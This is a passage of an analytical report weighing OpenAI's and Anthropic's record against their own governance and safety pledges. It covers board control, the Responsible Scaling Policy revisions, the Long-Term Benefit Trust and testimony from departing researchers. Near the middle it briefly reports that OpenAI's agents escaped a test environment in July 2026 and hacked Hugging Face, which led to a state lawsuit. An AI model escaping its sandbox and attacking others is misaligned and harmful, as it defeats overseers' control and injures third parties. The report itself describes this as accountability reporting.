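| Non-profit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |

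### What control the foundation keeps

Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), the foundation owns a special class of shares that gives its board the sole power to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and the board can also remove them. The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the company. On safety and security, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

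These powers have limits. Other shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation's board could choose to surrender its special shares, although it would have to notify Bonta's office before agreeing to give up control. On matters other than safety and security, the PBC's directors may weigh the mission against profit, as the directors of any other PBC may.

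A bigger weakness is that the foundation and the PBC have nearly the same board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review a year after the settlement, reports that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also serve on the PBC's board. Those nine would sometimes have to overrule decisions they had made as PBC directors. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. The foundation appointed him in September 2026 and also put him on the safety committee.

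Legal control can also be hard to use. In November 2023 the non-profit's board, which had more power then than it has now, dismissed Altman as chief executive, but he returned after nearly all employees backed him.

OpenAI defended the restructuring with the same argument about capital. It told Bonta that many investors had stayed away because they could not buy ordinary shares, and that others had made their money conditional on a change. That is a reason to offer ordinary shares, but it doesn't explain why the non-profit had to lose control, and later events suggest it didn't. By the spring of 2026, with the foundation still appointing the directors, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI revised its structure openly, but outsiders had to press it to preserve non-profit control, a safeguard it had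 advertised.

### Benefits for all

In its Charter, OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Nobody can fully test a promise about deploying such systems before they exist. OpenAI points to the free version of ChatGPT as evidence of good faith, and by May 2025 more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT. This is broad access, but it doesn't determine who will get the profits or make the decisions.

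The profit cap is easier to judge. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said the cap would help share the benefits and keep the company from having an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap two years later, which by its own earlier reasoning brought back that incentive.

In return, the foundation got a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time of the settlement, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The foundation may do better than it would have under the cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but it may do much worse if AGI produces the enormous profits that the cap was meant for. Not For Private Gain also worries that the right to extra shares gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed over caution.

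According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or around 0.025% of what it held at year-end. But it had owned the new stake for only two months. Its later grants will be a better test, because it has since announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society resilient to AI.

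The commitment to broad benefit when AGI arrives is still untested, but in the Charter OpenAI also promises that it "will always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" that could compromise broad benefit. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on evidence from Musk's lawsuit to argue that the company has not kept this promise. It says Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. It also says Altman had more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

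If the figures are right, OpenAI probably broke this promise, because a company that always worked to minimise conflicts would be unlikely to end up with so many. These holdings don't show that OpenAI got a bad deal, and directors can stay out of decisions in which they have an interest.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. So it wrote in its Charter that it would stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

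*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026, and concluded that the company would no longer do so. That conclusion goes too far, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the agreement with California requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain regards this as a renewed commitment, but concedes that the clause on stepping aside would be legally binding only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

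OpenAI could deny that any project has met the condition. It told Bonta about the threat from well-funded competitors such as xAI, Meta and Google, and it could say that none of them is value-aligned. Anthropic is a harder case because it professes a focus on safety. Desmarais reports that by April 2026 its valuation was on a par with OpenAI's. Even so, OpenAI could deny that Anthropic was ahead, or that AGI was likely within two years. The Charter doesn't say who decides whether the condition has been met, or what should happen if two companies are equally close.

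This promise is too vague to test, and OpenAI could have made it clearer. It said it would work out the details "in case-by-case agreements". In 2023 OpenAI cited the promise as evidence that its structure gave it good incentives, even though outsiders had no way to enforce it. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any plans for applying it.

### A fifth of the computing power

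In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years, making this the only promise discussed here with both a number and a deadline.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after about ten months. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with its work told Fortune that its allocation never came close to 20%.

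The pledge was still less exact than it sounded. OpenAI based the amount on the computing power it had in July 2023, so the promised computing became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI could also have saved most of the computing for later years, or let other teams use it for the same research, without breaking the pledge. To prove a breach, a critic would need OpenAI's records of who used its chips and for what.

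The evidence nonetheless suggests that OpenAI broke its promise. If it had meant to keep the promise, it would have had little reason to refuse the team computing power and then disband the team less than a quarter of the way through the promised period. If OpenAI did spend the promised amount on this research, it could answer the accusation by publishing the figures.

### What the courts have decided

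Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI argued that no binding agreement had required it to remain purely a non-profit, and that it could not develop advanced AI without vast funding, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

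On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form required jurors to stop once they had found the suit late. They never considered whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, so neither side can cite the case as proof that OpenAI kept or abandoned its mission.

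The verdict fits the view that OpenAI changed its structure openly, because the jury thought Musk knew, or should have known, about the shift toward profit years earlier. But Musk had unusual access to OpenAI. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that in early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into Tesla. This makes him a poor witness for the idea that OpenAI had to stay a non-profit, though the public's claim on a charity doesn't depend on his motives.

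Musk said he would appeal, but by August 2026 he had not filed a notice, because the judge had not yet entered a final judgment on these claims. Both sides were in mediation while the rest of the case, mostly about competition, continued. As of December 2026, the May ruling is the latest known decision on the mission claims.

Bonta sued OpenAI over a different matter on 16 November 2026, about a year after agreeing not to oppose its restructuring. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had failed to properly oversee tests of models it knew were dangerous. He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking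 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab had identified.

No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* lists both the company and the foundation as defendants, so the case is also relevant to the 2025 settlement. The agents ran on experimental models, so the foundation's power to halt releases would not have been enough to prevent the attack. But its safety committee was also responsible for overseeing how OpenAI developed its models.

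## Checking Anthropic against its own commitments

Anthropic can't dismiss its sharpest critics as rivals who would profit from its failure, as OpenAI could with Musk, because many of them fear AI for the same reasons its founders do. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the AI safety community as a group Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. These critics mostly share the ideal of careful development, so much of their case is that Anthropic has failed by its own standards.

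### Critics who share Anthropic's fears

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders were acting as "moderate accelerationists" before they founded the company. Dario Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Four of Anthropic's seven founders worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which Ellen thinks drew competitors' attention to building bigger models. By his count, the OpenAI team multiplied its training data by 100, its models' parameters by 1,000 and its computing power by 10,000 in about three years. He asks why people who wanted time for safety research would do this and then publish their methods.

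Ellen reports that they thought somebody else would soon build such models anyway, and that if they built the models first, they could make them safe before release. They also cited the overhang, an argument available to anyone who wants to race. Ellen replies that Google invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, but its executives would not invest much more in language models until ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, which Amodei had not intended, so being first did not give him the time he had hoped for. Ellen guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

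The research papers are public, but much of Ellen's account of what people at OpenAI wanted comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. All of this also happened before Anthropic had made any commitments, so it can't show that the company broke one, though it may show that some founders betrayed ideals they held as individuals.

An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic, but did not have time to respond in detail. The employee also described written conditions for quitting, which included a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and the abolition, without a good replacement, of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. A critic could judge Anthropic by these conditions, since at least one insider accepts them.

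Ellen also objects to Anthropic's 2024 partnership with Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir, which gave American intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude. He thinks a company committed to safety must not build systems used to kill people. But he acknowledges that Anthropic never ruled out military uses, and the company uses "safety" mainly to mean preventing catastrophes. This part of his case is therefore external critique, and he would need to defend his standard to people who think democracies should have the best weapons.

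Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI governance non-profits, makes a broader accusation in *Anthropic is untrustworthy*. He says the company's leaders have misled people, worked to weaken regulation, and taken contradictory positions that keep shifting toward OpenAI's. Samin expected employees to have an innocent explanation for each incident. He wanted them to ask whether all the incidents together were more likely if the leadership was honest or if it wasn't.

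This is a reasonable way to weigh evidence, but the shift towards OpenAI's positions is weaker evidence than he suggests. Two companies competing for the same customers and investors will probably grow more alike even if both are honest. One reader agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things", but thought Samin was trying more to lower trust in the company than to understand it. The reader also said that lab leaders sometimes need to change their minds. To show deception, a critic needs evidence that leaders said one thing while believing or planning another. Samin has some evidence of this kind, including new details about what leaders promised. But it rests partly on private accounts, as does the alleged promise not to push the frontier.

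### What the Responsible Scaling Policy required

Critics of the RSP have a firmer basis, because Anthropic publishes every version. In the first, from September 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level.

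The company therefore had to keep testing how close its models were to that level. It planned to test them comprehensively at least every three months, and to leave a margin so that it could detect danger before a model reached the threshold. The margin was a factor of six in "effective compute", a measure of how far developers have scaled up a model.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged these lapses posed minimal risk.

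These are the clearest documented breaches of the policy, and they are small. In response, Anthropic promised to track its compliance better, but it also extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, which it said nobody yet knew how to measure with confidence. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests are often bad, but they changed the policy to fit the company's conduct.

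Some people in the movement had doubted from the start that a voluntary policy could do much. Paul Christiano, then a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, encouraged them to support such policies, though he thought voluntary commitments were no substitute for regulation. Ellen reports that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was among those who found it misleading to present the policies as good enough for now.

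### What version 3.0 removed

In 2024 Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with narrower ones that depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. The new commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

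| If Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards and | 2023 version | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| it is clearly ahead of every competitor | Pause | Delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
| all competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| the race is close and a competitor is careless | Pause | No commitment to delay |

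The last row describes the situation that people in the movement fear most. Even when Anthropic is ahead, it has to wait only while it leads, and it decides for itself whether it does.

Anthropic's reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. It says of these safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

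This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and made the commitment anyway. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion of the change, a commenter called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and said that Anthropic could have written the condition into the original. Replacing the old rule did not breach it, but people who had relied on the pledge learned that Anthropic would not keep it if it expected to give up too much by doing so, which is when they most needed it.

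The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold the old policy set for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. This doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding a pause, because crossing that threshold required it to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. It had already published a report on much the same risk for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

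Suppose two labs adopt version 3.0 of the policy, are about equally close to a highly capable model, and have weak safeguards. Neither has to delay. If one can then make a strong case that its model is safe, the other has to stop until it can make an equally strong case, so the policy rewards the first lab to make one. But if a third competitor ignores safety, both labs can continue. The policy therefore helps keep labs careful as long as every serious competitor is careful.

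Anthropic also took on new duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. If it decides to proceed largely because its models add little to dangers that other companies already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop in such a case, but now it must explain its decision instead. Outsiders may learn more about the risks from these reports, but they can no longer expect Anthropic to stop by itself whenever its safeguards are inadequate.

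Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it clarified that it was always free to pause, and in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments don't require it. This statement of intent obliges Anthropic only to consider a pause.

Another change affects when the commitments apply. In July Anthropic specified that the threshold for a highly capable model would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the pace of research while progress from other sources slowed by half, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-reinforcing progress. Anthropic also no longer commits to showing unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must see them, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and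 the sensitivity of the material, but fewer people can now check its full reasoning.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

If Anthropic can rewrite its own policy, it matters who can stop it. The company's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The lawyers who helped design it explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that it would gain the power, over time, to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

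*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the agreement behind the Trust, so outsiders could not tell how easily stockholders could override it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority could change the arrangement, but critics complained that it had not said how large a supermajority was needed.

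Ellen objected to how the trustees had used their power. They had appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and another technology executive, both of whom Anthropic praised for their experience building large companies. The board's one somewhat independent safety researcher had left, and Ellen thought none of the trustees had expertise in making AI safe. Other critics suspected that Anthropic's executives strongly influenced whom the Trust chose. The appointments are on record, but these critics were guessing about private conversations.

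Employees defended the arrangement. One said the Trust had formal control and that it was fine to take a few months to find the right director. Another, who trusted the current leadership, thought it extremely important to have a legally binding check for when new people run the company and the financial stakes are higher. This employee saw the Trust as a backstop and had seen no problems with how it worked.

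Anthropic seems to have needed the Trust to reassure both investors and safety-minded employees, who wanted different things. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, TIME reported that Anthropic's general counsel had told investors the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Safety-minded employees would want directors who could dismiss a reckless chief executive. An employee later said the TIME article contained several errors. A critic answered that Anthropic should then have corrected them, since they were convenient for the company. That seems fair if the errors concerned the Trust's powers, but the employee didn't say what they were.

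Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, is better evidence. The filing states that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly and has to work through the directors it elects.

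The Trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. If the Trust and the founders disagreed, the Trust could therefore count on only three of the seven votes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

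Whether this is a failure depends on what the Trust was for. The structure offers strong protection against investors who want faster profits, because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders or choose the Trust's directors. But it is a weak check on the founders, who own a great deal of Anthropic stock themselves. Anthropic never promised that the Trust could overrule its founders, but people who joined because of the Trust may well have assumed it could.

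Mowshowitz, who also writes about AI risk, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. When a new trustee with a background in law and international affairs joined, Anthropic quoted Shah on the importance of understanding geopolitical competition. These are useful skills, but Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise trustees should have. A critic can therefore ask, by the company's own standard, which trustee could tell whether a Risk Report was wrong. This question became more pressing in April, when Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

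### Its record on legislation

In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic gave up stricter rules for itself because its competitors don't follow them, so it has a strong reason to want rules that everyone must follow. Its critics, however, accuse it of weakening such rules.

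The main example is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The bill would have applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Anthropic had told investors that its next big model would need a tenth of that. Anthropic objected to letting the state enforce the rules before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency to set them. The company preferred to make developers liable after a catastrophe. It argued that the field had no established best practices, and that officials who had never built frontier models might hold back innovation without making anyone safer.

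After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom cautiously supporting it. Many of the bill's supporters welcomed the letter, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Ellen thinks the support came too late to make up for the damage, and Samin says that Anthropic lobbied to kill and water down useful regulation. Anthropic's public objections leave no doubt that it tried to weaken the bill. Whether it wanted the bill to fail is harder to establish, and critics' claims about its motives rely partly on people's accounts of what happened in private.

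Anthropic's objection about best practices was reasonable at the time, and the company still says it can't specify in advance which tests will be needed. But a company that thinks one mistake could be catastrophic should be uneasy about relying on liability, because courts can't compensate anyone if humanity is extinct. In 2026 Anthropic recommended that outsiders judge developers' safety arguments, which is closer to what it resisted in 2024. It may have learned something in between. If so, it could say that and explain why its earlier objections no longer apply.

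In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. Ellen counts this as a major contribution, but notes that Amodei also wanted state laws to be "narrowly focused on transparency". By November 2026 Amodei was asking for more. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents five elements as a minimum for effective legislation and opposes any broad federal override of state laws. Amodei's positions and the company's $20 million donation to Public First make it hard to argue that Anthropic simply opposes regulation. A fairer complaint is that in 2024 the company helped weaken a bill that would also have bound its competitors.

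### What changed in late 2026

Anthropic met at least one of its new safety goals early. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The company had aimed to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses by January 2027. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for an outside reviewer to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans a policy framework on how fast AI research should go.

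The October share filing was less encouraging to critics. Mowshowitz concluded from it that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic did warn investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) argued that the filing left the company room to interpret that purpose.

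Anthropic slowed down on 30 November, at least in one respect. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He also says there that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice.

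The pause is evidence against reading version 3.0 to mean that Anthropic would never stop unless its competitors did. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice, because the company's shares rose on the news. The pause also covers only general release, so Anthropic can still train stronger models and use them internally. The 2023 policy would have required it to stop development too if its safeguards were inadequate. As of December 2026, the latest known version of the policy is 3.4, and Anthropic has not restored the old pledge.

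## Weighing the testimony of researchers who left

Anthropic's published policies show which pledges it dropped, but not how its leaders argued for dropping them or who objected. A critic has to learn that from people who worked there, and those who speak most freely have usually left. OpenAI's former staff have been testifying against it since 2024.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. An organisation can lose its best critics through exit, because the people who care most about how well it does are often the first to leave.

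Hirschman also saw that exit means something different when an organisation affects everyone. A driver who dislikes one make of car can buy another and forget the first, but a researcher who thinks her lab may cause a catastrophe will still have to live with the consequences after she resigns. Her choice is whether to object from inside or from outside. Hirschman noticed that this can keep people in bad organisations for too long, because the more dangerous the organisation becomes, the more important it seems for sensible people to stay.

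A resignation is evidence about a lab only if the person saw something there. Someone whose team asked for computing power and didn't get it can testify to that. Someone who leaves because he fears next year's models is making a forecast, which outsiders may be able to make just as well. If the witness gave up a lot of money to speak, we have more reason to think he is sincere, but sincere people can still misread what they saw.

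### OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI professed to put safety first as AI grew more capable, but Leike said that its safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time. He knew firsthand whether his team got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Altman, his former boss, did not dispute the complaint and replied that Leike was right that OpenAI had a lot more to do. This makes it matter less that Leike soon joined Anthropic and could be suspected of running down a competitor.

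Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left the month before. The Decoder quotes him as saying that he had hoped OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and had gradually lost trust in its leaders. Nobody else can check a loss of trust, but he more specifically described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said the communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence on what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

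Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, supports Kokotajlo's claim that publishing had become harder there, but doesn't share his anger. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry and that he had helped to write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. He also thought that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision. Since the two men agree about publishing despite feeling so differently about the company, the claim is probably true.

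By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over the previous few months, according to Fortune (2024). They did not all leave for the same reason, so the figure is less damning than it looks. John Schulman, a co-founder who moved to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to the work. He may have said this out of politeness, but a critic who quotes Leike should also quote Schulman.

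### Agreements not to criticise

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Kokotajlo therefore did not have to give up his shares, but he expected to lose them when he refused the terms, and that expectation is the evidence of his sincerity.

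These terms affect how we should read other former employees' silence. Before May 2024, a former employee who said nothing bad about OpenAI might have been satisfied with the company or might have signed the standard agreement. Paul Christiano signed it when he left in 2021, but he did not discuss this publicly until a reader asked him in September 2026. He said he held no OpenAI shares.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories pointed out that laws protecting whistleblowers mostly cover reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an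 independent expert body, and not to punish anyone who went public after those routes had failed. In Hirschman's terms, they wanted to be able to use voice without first having to exit. OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and had an anonymous hotline, which meets only part of the request.

### A court brief and a request for figures

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Ngo, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They appealed to the ideal of non-profit control, which OpenAI was then planning to end. They said that OpenAI's leaders had told staff this control was critical to the mission and had used it to attract recruits. Employees are good witnesses to this because they heard what the company told them before they joined. OpenAI answered that the non-profit wasn't going anywhere, but this didn't address their objection that the non-profit would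 lose control.

Steven Adler, who also signed the brief, had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, including on tests for dangerous capabilities. In January 2025 he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". He thought even a lab that wanted to be careful would feel pressure to speed up, because others could cut corners to catch up. His argument supports an immanent critique of the plan to be careful at the frontier, but he could have made it without working at OpenAI.

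Adler was more useful as a former insider that October, when Altman said OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems among ChatGPT's users. Adler replied in the *New York Times* that the public deserved proof. OpenAI published estimates that week of how many users showed signs of a crisis, but he also wanted earlier figures so that people could tell whether the problem had shrunk. Readers did not have to take his word, since OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the data.

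### Anthropic's departures in 2026

Fewer people had publicly left Anthropic over safety before 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February of that year. In his letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he says he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the company, where people constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He appealed to the ideal of living by one's values but did not accuse anyone of breaking a particular commitment.

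In *Doom and Gloom*, Landymore called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma says he gave more detail in two internal documents, one of them about transparency and accountability, but that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. Outsiders know that he had a complaint but cannot judge whether it was a good one, and the letter contains no allegation definite enough for Anthropic to refute. Outsiders should not assume a scandal, especially as he also praised his colleagues' integrity and willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic.

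Jacob Coxon drew far more attention when he announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

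Fortune published Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) under a headline about what Coxon "saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that it would, because people under pressure to race cut corners. His evidence about Anthropic therefore consists mostly of what his colleagues believed and his prediction of what those beliefs would lead to.

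Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up a good deal of money, but he kept his OpenAI shares. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, and that after people ridiculed him he committed to donating their full value to AI safety organisations. Those shares make his criticism of OpenAI more credible, because the criticism could have cost him money, but they are not evidence of how well he understood Anthropic.

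An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company also cited its RSP as setting out when to slow development. Citing the policy is a poor answer to Coxon because it no longer commits Anthropic to delay in the kind of race he described.

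Two employees who had stayed at Anthropic supported the part of Coxon's account about what people there believe and why they continue. Hubinger agreed that they believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Neither said that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and a person could accept all the facts they gave and still think it right to continue.

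Shaya Zarkesh had more time to observe Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and left in the late summer of 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) comes closer to a full immanent critique than any of the others. He believes Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted people who understood the risks to develop AGI. But people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify compromising on safety to do so.

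Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it cannot trust others to lead, so if it came to think better of OpenAI, it would find its own acceleration harder to defend. An agreement to slow down would require the companies to trust each other. The belief that careful people should lead may therefore make those people less willing to accept an agreement that would let every company be careful. Coxon, another insider, gives this argument some support, since he had also noticed what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

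Zarkesh is a good witness to how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind, and to his own motivated reasoning, which he says he did not fully recognise until he left. He is a weaker witness for his claims that Anthropic pushed OpenAI and Google to race harder and helped Chinese developers who trained their models on its models' outputs, because those claims depend on what happened at other companies. He also changed his mind partly through hundreds of conversations after he resigned, so some of the letter is informed opinion rather than testimony.

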